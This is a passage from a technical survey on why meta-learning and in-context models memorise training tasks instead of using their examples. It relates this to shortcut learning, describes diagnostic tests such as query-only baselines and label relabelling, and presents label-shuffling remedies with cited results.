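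Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, agree with Pan and colleagues, but for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Here the task data is an instruction ℓ, and the query is a camera image v. In most robot datasets the image nearly determines the instruction. If a drawer is in view, for example, the instruction is probably to open or close it. Xu and colleagues prove that if the remaining uncertainty, H(ℓ|v), is at most ε, the best policy that sees only the image has a training loss at most ε higher than the best policy that also reads the instruction. This bound is the ceiling H(T|x*) from the previous section, with the instruction in place of the task. They also assert, without proof, that the image-only policy is simpler because it ignores an input, and conclude that training will tend towards it.

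Yin and colleagues count what the model has to store about each task, while Xu and colleagues count the machinery needed to read and use another input. *Description length* measures both on one scale. It is the length of a message that gives all the training answers to someone who already has the queries and the task data. The message first describes the model, then lists corrections to its wrong predictions. The solution with the shorter message is better overall.

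The following numbers are invented. Suppose it takes 20 bits to store what the model needs to remember about one object. Suppose a general procedure for working out a reference pose from examples takes 2,000 bits, however many objects there are. The procedure is slightly less accurate than memory, so each training picture needs an extra 0.1 bits of corrections. With 100 pictures per object, this comes to 10 bits per object. Both solutions need the same machinery to process images, so that cost cancels out. For n objects, the lengths are

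memorising: 20n
adapting: 2,000 + 10n

| Training objects | Memorising, in bits | Adapting, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 7,000 |

With 50 objects, memorising is simpler, as Xu and colleagues would expect. With 500, the procedure is simpler, as Yin and colleagues would expect, because memorising that many objects takes more information than specifying the procedure. Neither claim holds for every set of tasks, and nobody has measured these amounts for the pose network. Robot datasets with thousands of images and few distinct instructions would be towards the top of the table.

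The number of pictures per object matters too. With 200 pictures per object instead of 100, the corrections take 20 bits per object, so adapting takes 2,000 + 20n bits, which is more than memorising takes for any number of objects. More data from the same tasks can therefore favour memorisation, because small differences in accuracy add up while the number of bits needed to store a task stays the same.

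As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose a penalty on the information in the weights. With 50 objects, penalising all the weights equally would push the model towards memorising. Their penalty exempts the weights that process the task data, which removes the 2,000 bits in the example. Adapting then takes 500 bits and memorising takes 1,000, so the remedy can work even when memorising is the simpler solution overall.

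Gradient descent doesn't calculate description lengths, but in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found good experimental evidence that it behaves as though it did in small transformers. In one of their three set-ups, each task is an urn with its own mixture of coloured balls. The transformer receives a series of draws from an urn and predicts the next one. A memorising predictor compares the draws with every urn in the training set and bases its forecast on those that fit best. A generalising predictor mostly counts the colours drawn so far, which also works for urns outside the training set.

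Both predictors use the draws, so even the memorising one identifies the task, whereas the pose network ignores the task data. The trade-off is similar, though: remembering urns makes a predictor more complex, and not remembering them makes its predictions less accurate. Wurgaft and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a network's weighting of the two predictors depends on their loss and complexity. With only three adjustable numbers, the model closely predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training, including under conditions not used to set those numbers.

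Loss alone would not explain the results. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares ideal predictors on training sequences and finds that a generalising predictor overtakes one kind of memorising predictor as the training data becomes more varied. But a more capable memorising predictor still performs best on those sequences, and the generalising predictor comes close to it only when the sequences are very long. If a network could easily store its training tasks, minimising loss would therefore do little to make it generalise.

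In the experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. With an intermediate number of tasks, the network first behaved like the generalising predictor, then like the memorising one as training continued. This is the same effect as with the extra pictures in the invented example. The more predictions a network makes, the more a small gain in accuracy matters relative to the fixed amount of storage needed.

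## How this failure relates to shortcut learning in general

A model that ignores its task data is an example of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. Research on better-known shortcuts helps explain why models memorise tasks, but the two problems require different tests to detect and different data to fix.

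### Between overfitting and the intended solution

Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the data on which they work. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on held-out examples from the same distribution. A shortcut works on both and fails only when the distribution changes. The intended solution still works after that change.

They illustrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed, because it had learned where each shape appeared. It could also have solved the training pictures by judging shape or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data favoured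 one of these rules over the others, but the network's design affected which one it learned. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, could not have used location in this way.

Another of their examples closely resembles task memorisation. A network detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine this with that hospital's pneumonia rate. If each hospital is a task, the network identified the task from the query and used a stored fact about it, as the pose network does with its objects.

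### Judging a hypothesis without its premise

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer should depend on both sentences.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, a widely used dataset, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets of another, MultiNLI. Guessing among three equally common labels would score about 33%. The paper attributes these results to the way crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. For example, one premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the contradicting hypothesis says she is *not* taking money for them. Negation is an easy way to write a contradiction, so the word "not" helps a classifier predict that label. *Hypothesis Only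 Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) extended the test to ten datasets, and on six of them a hypothesis-only model did significantly better than always choosing the most common label.

The problem remains when language models replace the crowd workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found that single words were enough to beat the most-common-label baseline on such data.

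These baselines measure how much a model could achieve on the dataset without the premise, but a model trained on both sentences may still use both. To test the model itself, an experimenter can replace the premise with an uninformative one. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) did this with RoBERTa, a language model trained on the inference task. RoBERTa's accuracy was 23.3 percentage points higher on hypotheses with known give-aways than on those without, where it did worse than chance.

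A hypothesis-only score can also be close to the full model's score because the questions are too hard, even when the model has learned to use premises. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced test sets collected to defeat existing models. On the second of its three rounds, RoBERTa scored 43.3% with the premise and 42.6% without it. After the same training, it scored 83.5% on SNLI with the premise and only 47.0% without it, which shows that it had learned to use premises but found the new questions too hard.

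### Answering questions about a missing picture

Visual question answering has a similar history. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) reports that in an early dataset, answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. People rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless there is one. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) therefore added a second, similar picture with a different answer for almost every question. These pairs work like mutually exclusive tasks, because the question alone no longer determines the answer. Models trained on the original dataset did poorly on the balanced one.

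Recent models still get many such questions right without the picture. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six benchmarks. Without images, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images.

That ratio overstates the problem, because even a model that guesses on multiple-choice questions keeps some of its accuracy. On *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, commercial models averaged about 72.7% with the visual evidence and 51.5% without it, so they kept 71% of their accuracy. But chance was 25.9%. Counting only accuracy above chance, they kept 25.6 of 46.8 percentage points, or about 55%, which is still a lot for questions that are supposed to require a picture.

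Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model with 3 billion weights on a public set of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading image-reading models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. As with the hypothesis-only classifiers, this is evidence that many of the questions can be answered from the text alone, but it doesn't show that the other models ignore X-rays when they have them.

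When Asadi and colleagues asked about pictures they had not attached, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. They also found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when told the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was left out without mention. Benchmark designers often use this kind of prompt to find questions that don't need the image, so they may miss some of these questions.

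Other benchmarks leak much less. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess* (2026), six open models scored between 1.5% and 9.4% without the image. To locate the leak in a particular question, *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful* (2026) presents the question in four ways: complete, without the image, without the question text, and with only the answer options.

Training questions can also be answerable without the input they ask about. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) examined about 263,000 questions used to train models on video. Without the videos, GPT-5-mini answered 31% of them correctly, and 45% were answered correctly by at least one of three models, though some of those answers must have been lucky guesses.

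Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, connect these results to the training loss. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. They prove that the best model that ignores the image has a loss higher than the best model overall by exactly

I(A;V|Q)

This is the same quantity as I(y*;D|x*), with the image in place of the task data. If the question nearly determines the answer, a model gains almost nothing in training by reading the image. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that more data from the same distribution can't separate the two models. Strictly, this is true only when the quantity is zero. Otherwise the loss favours the model that reads the image, though perhaps by too little to affect training much.

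They also point out that ordinary training sets contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss never penalises a confident answer to one. To fix this, they add blank and wrong images to the training data and train the model to decline to answer. Across 15 training set-ups, the rate of unsupported answers to such inputs fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But the models also sometimes declined when the image was valid, on 3.5–25% of valid images in four runs of one model.

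### Why training prefers one cue to another

A leak makes a shortcut possible, but the network may not use it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that affect whether a network uses a cue. *Predictivity* is how reliably the cue indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily the network can extract the cue from the input.

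They built artificial datasets in which every input contained two cues. The core cue indicated the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut cue was equally or less reliable. To make the shortcut more available, they increased its scale in the input. They compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data, because even an ideal classifier gives some weight to the weaker of two correlated cues. The networks preferred the more available cue when both were equally predictive and, with a large enough difference in scale, even when it was less predictive. For example, networks relied too heavily on a cue that was right 85% of the time when its scale was 64 times that of the core cue. The bias was stronger in deeper networks and very small in linear models.

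Hermann and colleagues also derive a rule for a simplified network with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product

a × μ

where a is the cue's availability and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. A cue that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04. By this rule, the weaker cue wins once it is about 1.24 times as available as the stronger one. The derivation uses several approximations, so the exact threshold shouldn't be taken too seriously.

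The effect also appears in more realistic images. A standard image network trained to classify birds relied on the background more than an optimal classifier would. When Hermann and colleagues made the background smaller or removed its colour, the network did better on birds in unusual surroundings. But a shortcut's availability may be hard to separate in practice from its correlation with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its own measure of availability rose as this correlation grew stronger. The measure also missed a shortcut that the network learned after another one.

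Simplicity is one reason a cue may be easy to use. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define a cue's complexity as the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as the cue allows. In one experiment, they joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, pairing every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the class. Swapping the digits at random reduced the trained networks to chance accuracy, while swapping the photographs made no difference, which showed that the networks had ignored the photographs.

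Shah and colleagues then made the simple cue less reliable. In some of their artificial datasets, the simple cue allowed at most 95% accuracy, while the complex cues allowed 100%. Networks still relied on the simple cue alone, so the bias hurt their accuracy even on ordinary held-out data. Shah and colleagues conjecture that these results have wider relevance. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets, where cues are easier to define, and establish the bias more rigorously for networks with one hidden layer.

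Availability is a plausible explanation of task memorisation. In the pose tasks, the network can recognise a familiar object directly from the query picture, but it can use the reference pose in D only after comparing several labelled pictures with the query. However, neither group tested a cue that a network has to work out from examples. Counting the pieces of a boundary also doesn't show whether a stored list of poses is simpler than a procedure for inferring them.

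When several solutions fit the training data equally well, small accidents can decide which one the network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They found that such models, sometimes differing only in the random seed, could behave very differently in *stress tests*, which check how a model responds to specially designed inputs. They contrast this with a *structural* failure, where the best model for the training distribution has to use a misleading cue. One example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information from the doctors' judgement that might not be visible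 in the image.

In the pose experiments, similar runs had different outcomes, which suggests underspecification. But the runs that memorised had lower training error, so the training objective also slightly favoured the wrong solution.

Reinforcement learning has a counterpart called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward and, as with the stars and moons, the training data didn't determine which rule to learn. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. Placing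 the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to reach coins anywhere.

### Task memorisation as a shortcut

Rajendran and colleagues call task memorisation "just a classical machine learning problem in disguise". In their view, the model relies too much on one of its two inputs, and the two inputs could just as well be different sets of pixels in one image.

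Several methods used to study other shortcuts also apply directly to this one. Training a network on the query alone is the same test as training a classifier on the hypothesis alone. Giving a model another task's support set corresponds to giving it an uninformative premise. Renumbering the classes in few-shot classification has the same effect as pairing each question with two pictures that have different answers, because the query or the question alone no longer determines the answer.

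The comparison is less exact for held-out data, because an engineer can hold out either queries or entire tasks. The pose network's failure looks like a shortcut when queries are held out, because the test doesn't reveal it, but it looks like overfitting to a sample of fifty objects when the test uses held-out objects from the same collection.

If cows nearly always appear on grass in the training distribution, a classifier that detects cows by looking for grass will do well on any held-out sample from that distribution. Someone has to think of testing it on an unusual image, such as a cow on a beach, to expose the shortcut. Task memorisation, by contrast, may be exposed just by holding out some ordinary tasks, provided that the query doesn't also determine the answers in those tasks.

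The same distinction applies to collecting more data. Adding photographs of cows on grass doesn't make grass a worse cue, and adding pictures of the same fifty objects doesn't prevent memorisation. Geirhos and colleagues observe that shortcuts rarely disappear just because a dataset gets larger. But adding *tasks* from the same distribution can help with memorisation, because the network must store more for each one, whereas the grass rule takes no more storage for a million cows than for a thousand.

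This also affects how badly a model fails. The word "not" remains a useful clue in new sentences from the same dataset, so a hypothesis-only classifier still beats chance on them. A stored reference pose is useful only for its own object, and on new objects the memorising CNP did no better than a constant guess.

Remedies don't always carry over either. Ahmed and colleagues could add blank images to the training data to teach a model to decline to answer when it receives one, which is what it should do. But a model that receives a new task with good examples should learn from them. Training it to decline when the examples don't match the query might make it check D, but wouldn't teach it how to infer a new reference pose.

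### Does a shortcut need an intended solution?

Calling a rule a shortcut seems to assume there is a right way to solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". They add that copying human judgement isn't always the aim, since in medicine a designer may want a model to outperform people. If an unfamiliar rule gives correct answers wherever the model will be used, it is hard to say what is wrong with it.

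One reply is to replace the intended solution with a mathematical standard. Hermann and colleagues compare a network with the statistically optimal classifier and call it biased if it relies on a cue more than the data justifies. This works for their artificial datasets, but not for task memorisation. If the query determines the answer in every training task, an optimal classifier for those tasks doesn't need the task data D, so a memorising network would show no bias by this standard.

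D'Amour and colleagues offer a more useful standard. They ask designers to write down how the model should behave, as a kind of contract, and then run stress tests that could show the model breaking it. Designers don't need to know how the ideal model would work inside. For the pose model, the contract might require an average error below one unit on an object the model has never seen, given 15 labelled pictures. A network that has memorised fifty objects would break that contract, though it could meet one that covered only those fifty.

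## Testing whether a trained model uses the task data

The pose model doesn't meet its specification if its average error on unfamiliar objects is above one unit, but that error alone doesn't show the cause. The model may have memorised its training objects, or it may have learned a way of using examples that works only for those objects. These faults have different remedies, so an engineer needs further tests to tell which one the model has.

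### Training a second model on the queries alone

The query-only network from the checklist before training can also be compared with the full model after training. If the query-only network's loss on held-out queries from the training tasks is as low as the full model's, those tasks can be solved equally well without D.

Even if a query-only model can solve the training tasks, the full model may still have learned to adapt using the task data D. MAML did so in the fixed-label Omniglot experiment by Rajendran and colleagues, where a query-only network could also have solved every training task. A query-only model may even have a lower loss than a model that adapts, as the memorising runs did in the pose experiments.

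The opposite result is stronger evidence about the full model. If its loss is clearly lower than the query-only model's, it is probably using information from D, though the query-only network may instead have been too small or needed more training. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made many tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels with a different random matrix for each task and reassigning the ten labels. The number of tasks that a query-only network could fit grew in proportion to its size. A small network can therefore fail on tasks that a larger one could memorise, so the query-only network should be at least as large as the full model.

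### Accuracy before and after adaptation

With MAML, an engineer can measure accuracy on queries from the training tasks, first with the starting weights and then after the gradient steps on D. The first measurement is the *pre-update accuracy*. If it is close to 100%, the gradient steps can barely improve it.

Yin and colleagues report pre-update accuracy for their fixed-label versions of Omniglot and MiniImagenet. MAML's accuracy on the training tasks was close to 100% after the gradient steps, so a low pre-update accuracy means that most of the final accuracy came from those steps.

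| Task set | Chance | Training tasks, before any step | New tasks, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 5% | 99.2% | 7.8% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | 5% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| MiniImagenet, 5-way 1-shot | 20% | 99.4% | 26.3% |
| MiniImagenet, 5-way 5-shot | 20% | 21.0% | 41.6% |

Both 1-shot models memorised their training tasks. They classified over 99% of training queries correctly before taking an adaptation step, but did little better than chance on new classes.

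A low starting score doesn't prove that a model adapts well. The 5-shot MiniImagenet model started at 21.0%, close to chance, so nearly all of its training accuracy depended on the gradient steps. Yet it reached only 41.6% on new classes, compared with 51.0% for the nearest-neighbour rule, most likely because of learner overfitting. When Yin and colleagues added their penalty on the information in the weights, MAML started at almost the same level, 20.2%, but reached 53.8% on new classes.

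For 5-shot Omniglot, pre-update accuracy varied across runs as widely as the scores on new tasks did, with a standard deviation of 38.9 percentage points. An engineer should therefore diagnose each run separately.

A low pre-update score also doesn't prove that it matters *which* examples the model receives. Suppose a network has memorised the correct answer m(x), either 1 or −1, to every training query, but multiplies it by a weight s:

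ŷ = s·m(x)

With s = 0, the model answers 0 to everything. Since y = m(x) and m(x)² = 1, the gradient of the squared error with respect to s is 2(s − 1), which is −2 at the start. One step of size 0.5 gives s = 1, which makes every answer correct. Examples from any training task would produce the same step. The model improves greatly after its update even though it has memorised all the answers and learned nothing about the current task. The accuracy figures for 5-shot MiniImagenet can't rule out something similar, but replacing the examples with those from another task would rule it out.

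### The first answer and the last

An in-context learner takes no gradient steps, but an engineer can make a similar comparison by measuring its accuracy at each position in a sequence of examples. The first answer can depend only on the query, while the last can also depend on all the examples before it.

Kirsch and colleagues trained transformers on different numbers of MNIST tasks and subtracted each one's accuracy at the start of a sequence from its accuracy at the end. They tested the transformers on training tasks, new MNIST tasks, and new tasks made from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Transformers trained on few tasks had memorised them and didn't improve over the sequence. With more training tasks, they improved, but only on tasks from training, which is the pattern of task identification. Transformers trained on many tasks improved on all three sets.

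A model's failure to improve with examples can also be harmless. Kirsch and colleagues include the case of a model that does well on unseen tasks from its first answer because it doesn't need examples, so the engineer has to check the accuracies themselves as well as the difference between them.

A higher score with examples doesn't show which information in them the model used. A language model's score might rise after two examples just because they show that the answer should be the word "positive" or "negative" instead of a full sentence.

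### Replacing or relabelling the task data

The most direct test follows from the definition of complete memorisation. The engineer keeps the weights and queries fixed, replaces the task data D with another task's examples, and counts how many answers change. Accuracy alone could miss changes, because it stays the same if one answer becomes correct and another becomes incorrect.

Yin and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their sine waves. When they fixed the amplitude code in the query and took the examples from different waves, the CNP's curve still followed the code.

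A variant is to keep the example inputs and change their labels. If the change follows a consistent rule, a model that learns the rule from the relabelled examples should apply it to the query. A model that only recognises a familiar task from the inputs will tend to give the original labels.

If the model's answers change when the task data D is altered, the model is sensitive to D, but D may not be helping it. Examples from the wrong task may also be unlike anything in the model's training data, and so disrupt it in ways that ordinary examples wouldn't.

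If a model's answers stay the same after an engineer changes the labels, the model may still be using them, especially if only some were changed. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) extracted the procedure that transformers used to classify points from labelled examples, and found that it averages over many examples. The same procedure appeared when 30% of the labels were wrong. With ten examples of each of five classes, about seven examples in each class would keep the right label, and the three wrong labels would be spread over the other four classes. The right label would still be by far the most common, so accuracy may drop only slightly even when the model makes full use of the labels.

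### Changed labels in language models

Relabelling is especially useful for language models because they have often encountered a task before being given examples of it. A model can recognise a film review followed by "positive" or "negative" as a sentiment task even if the label is wrong.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights. Each prompt contained 16 examples, and the researchers replaced the correct labels with random ones. For nearly all the models, scores fell by no more than 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. MetaICL, the only model trained specifically to learn from examples in its prompt, lost 0.1–0.9 points. Min and colleagues suggest that this training encourages a model to rely on simple features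 of the examples, such as their format, and to ignore the rest.

The examples still mattered. Replacing their inputs with random sentences from other text lowered scores by 3–16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5–16 points when the models predicted the label directly. The models therefore used D to work out what kind of text and answers to expect, but relied little on which label went with which input. There were exceptions. On one set of financial sentences, assigning labels at random lowered the GPT-J model's score by nearly 14 points.

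Averaging can't explain the small drops here, because completely random labels contain no information about the rule. But a sensible learner that finds no pattern in the labels would rely on what it already knows. The same learner might follow examples that consistently obeyed a new rule.

Wei and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* by reversing the labels in the examples while scoring answers against the original labels. On questions with two possible answers, a model that ignores the reversal keeps its accuracy. If it follows the reversal perfectly, a model with 90% accuracy would drop to 10%. Accuracy for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It changed much less for small models, and for GPT-3 models it fell no lower than about chance. A score near chance is hard to interpret because the model may be following the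 examples half the time or just guessing.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as "foo" and "bar". They compared Google's PaLM models before and after instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks described in words. The tuned models were better at learning the meaningless labels, by 9.6 percentage points for the smallest model. But they were worse at following reversed labels. Their accuracy, scored against the original labels, never fell below chance, whereas one untuned model's accuracy fell to 31%. A model can thus learn from examples but fail to adopt a new meaning for "positive", so testing only reversed labels may lead an engineer to underestimate how well it learns.

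*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models also usually did significantly worse with reversed labels.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated *task recognition*, which corresponds to task identification, from *task learning* by comparing random labels with meaningless ones on 16 datasets. Accuracy with random labels, which they attribute to task recognition, was above chance even for small models but barely rose with model size or the number of examples. Accuracy with meaningless labels, their measure of task learning, rose with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with meaningless labels as with the normal ones. The experimenters removed all descriptions of the task and reassigned the meaningless labels for every prompt to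 prevent the models from using existing associations. They acknowledge that a model might still be matching the pattern to a concept it has already learned. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, later found that the two abilities compete during pre-training.

Newer small models still have trouble with reversed labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1–12 billion weights. With eight examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of film-review sentences correctly when the labels were right and 47.4% when they were reversed. It gave the reversed label for the other 52.6%, so it neither ignored the examples nor learned the new rule. One reversed example lowered accuracy on sentiment questions by 5–10 percentage points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. More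 examples might have changed the model's answers more, since Wei and colleagues used 16 per class.

Krishna Kumar also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. This isn't evidence of anything, because the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, and no answer can match both.

A model can also follow labels too readily. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested six models on prompts with eight examples that all had the same misleading label, such as "dog" when the right answer to the query was "cat". Their accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51–86% when the labels were shuffled, and the effect was stronger in larger models. The labels affected the answers, but a model that copied the most common label would also have low accuracy, so this result doesn't show that the models learned how labels relate to inputs. The paper points out that identical labels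 are strong evidence of a task in which the answer never changes.

These recent results don't settle how the largest current models behave. To find out, an engineer has to run the tests on the specific model, preferably with both reversed and meaningless labels.

### Scores on new tasks

Testing on new tasks is the only direct way to find out whether a model uses the task data as its designer intended. Its score should be compared with two others. The first is the same model's score on the same queries without useful examples. If that score is just as high, the model probably needed only the queries, and the test is weak evidence about whether it can adapt. The second is the score of an ordinary learner given the same examples, because some tasks are too hard to learn from so few.

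Kirsch and colleagues' transformer illustrates the second comparison. After training on MNIST tasks, it received 99 examples of each new task. It classified 73.7% of images correctly on new MNIST tasks but only 19.4% on tasks made from CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, where chance is 10%. A network trained on the same number of examples by ordinary gradient descent scored only 14.8% on the CIFAR10 tasks, so the transformer's low score there does not show that it failed to adapt. The transformer also scored 100% on datasets that paired random inputs with random labels, where stored knowledge of the training tasks does not help.

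### Matching results to a diagnosis

The table below combines the tests on one trained model. "Without D" means before the first gradient step or the first example. "Poor" means worse than a reasonable learner would do with the same examples. The table leaves out training a query-only model because that test shows what the training tasks require, not what the full model does. Results may fall between two rows, since a model can memorise some tasks and adapt to others.

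If the diagnosis from the table is learner overfitting, relabelling a training task can narrow it further. If the model still predicts the old labels, it is probably identifying the task and recalling the answers.

| Training tasks without D | Training tasks with D | Answers when another task's examples replace D | New tasks with D | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Hardly change | Poor | Memorisation |
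| Good | Good | Hardly change | Good | The query is enough, so the model doesn't need D |
| Poor | Good | Hardly change | Poor | Memorisation that appears only after an update, whatever the examples |
| Poor | Good | Change | Poor | Learner overfitting, possibly through task identification |
| Poor | Good | Change | Good | Successful adaptation |
| Poor | Poor | Either | Poor | The model hasn't learned the training tasks |

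## Changing the training data so that the task data is needed

If tests show that a model has memorised its training tasks, the most direct remedy is to change those tasks so that the same query has different answers in different tasks. The model then has to use the task data D to lower its training loss. This can also do harm, because in some problems the model should learn the link between a query and its answer.

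### Shuffling the labels

Few-shot classification normally includes these contradictions. For each task, the training program draws a few classes and numbers them at random, so dogs might be class 3 in one task and class 1 in the next. A model that sees only the picture can then do no better than guess the class number. The shuffling doesn't require new pictures or extra labelling.

Rajendran and colleagues point out that shuffling labels is the reverse of ordinary data augmentation. Ordinary augmentation changes the input and keeps the label, as when a rotated picture of a dog is still labelled "dog", so it adds examples of the same task and leaves H(Y|X) unchanged. Shuffling assigns different labels to the same inputs, which turns one task into many. Some researchers had rotated Omniglot characters to create extra classes, but that doesn't prevent memorisation either, because a network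 can also memorise a fixed label for a rotated character.

### A random key for the labels

Rajendran and colleagues generalise shuffling to other kinds of label. Each time a task comes up, the training program draws a random key ε and uses it to change every label in the task:

y′ = g(ε, y)

The support set and the queries share a key. The paper compares this to encryption, where the model has to work out the key from the support set before it can answer a query correctly. The two must share the key because if the program drew a new one for every label, the labels would be noisy and no support set could help predict them.

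Their theorem gives the amount of uncertainty that the key adds:

H(Y′|X) = H(Y|X) + H(ε)

It requires the key ε to be independent of the input x and the label y, and the map from (ε, x, y) to (x, y′) to be one-to-one. The second condition means that the input and the changed label y′ together determine both the original label and the key.

The proof starts from the definitions H(Y′|X) = H(X,Y′) − H(X) and H(Y|X) = H(X,Y) − H(X). Because of the one-to-one condition, each pair (x, y′) comes from exactly one combination of ε, x and y, so its probability is p(ε)p(x, y). Taking logarithms and averaging gives H(X,Y′) = H(ε) + H(X,Y), and subtracting H(X) from both sides gives the theorem.

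Suppose there are five classes, numbered 0 to 4, and each picture has one original label, so H(Y|X) = 0. The simplest key is a cyclic shift, which adds the same random number to every label and wraps around from 4 to 0. If dogs move from class 1 to class 4, the key must be 3. The condition holds, so the shift adds log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of uncertainty, the most that five labels allow.

A full shuffle uses one of 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders as its key, which carries log₂ 120, or about 6.91 bits. But 24 of those orders turn class 1 into class 4, so the dog's new label doesn't determine which order the program drew. The one-to-one condition fails, so the theorem doesn't apply. H(Y′|X) still rises, but only by 2.32 bits, the same as for the cyclic shift.

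The two keys nevertheless make different demands on the model. With a cyclic shift, a network that has memorised the original labels needs only one labelled example to work out the shift, and then it knows the new label of every class in the task. It would use D in training and still fail on new classes, for which it has no original labels to shift. With a full shuffle, the dog's new label leaves four possibilities for the next class, then three, then two, so labelling all five classes takes

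log₂ 5 + log₂ 4 + log₂ 3 + log₂ 2 ≈ 6.91 bits

The original labels are then useless. H(Y′|X) doesn't capture this difference because it concerns a single query, so an engineer who can choose between the two should use the full shuffle.

### What shuffling changes in practice

To measure the effect of shuffling, Rajendran and colleagues removed it from standard benchmarks and then restored it in two stages. In the first version, the classes stayed in the same groups with the same labels throughout training. In the second, the groups stayed the same, but they shuffled the labels within each group. In the third, they restored full shuffling by also drawing new groups for every task. With the 64 training classes of MiniImagenet in groups of five, the number of possible tasks rises from about a dozen in the first version to more than 1,400 in the second and about 915 million in the third.

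| One example per class, accuracy on new classes | Fixed | Shuffled within groups | Fully shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniImagenet, MAML | 30.2% | 42.7% | 46.0% |
| MiniImagenet, prototypical networks | 32.5% | 32.5% | 37.2% |
| MiniImagenet, matching networks | 33.8% | 33.8% | 39.8% |
| D'Claw, MAML | 72.5% | 79.8% | 83.1% |
| Omniglot, MAML | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.7% |

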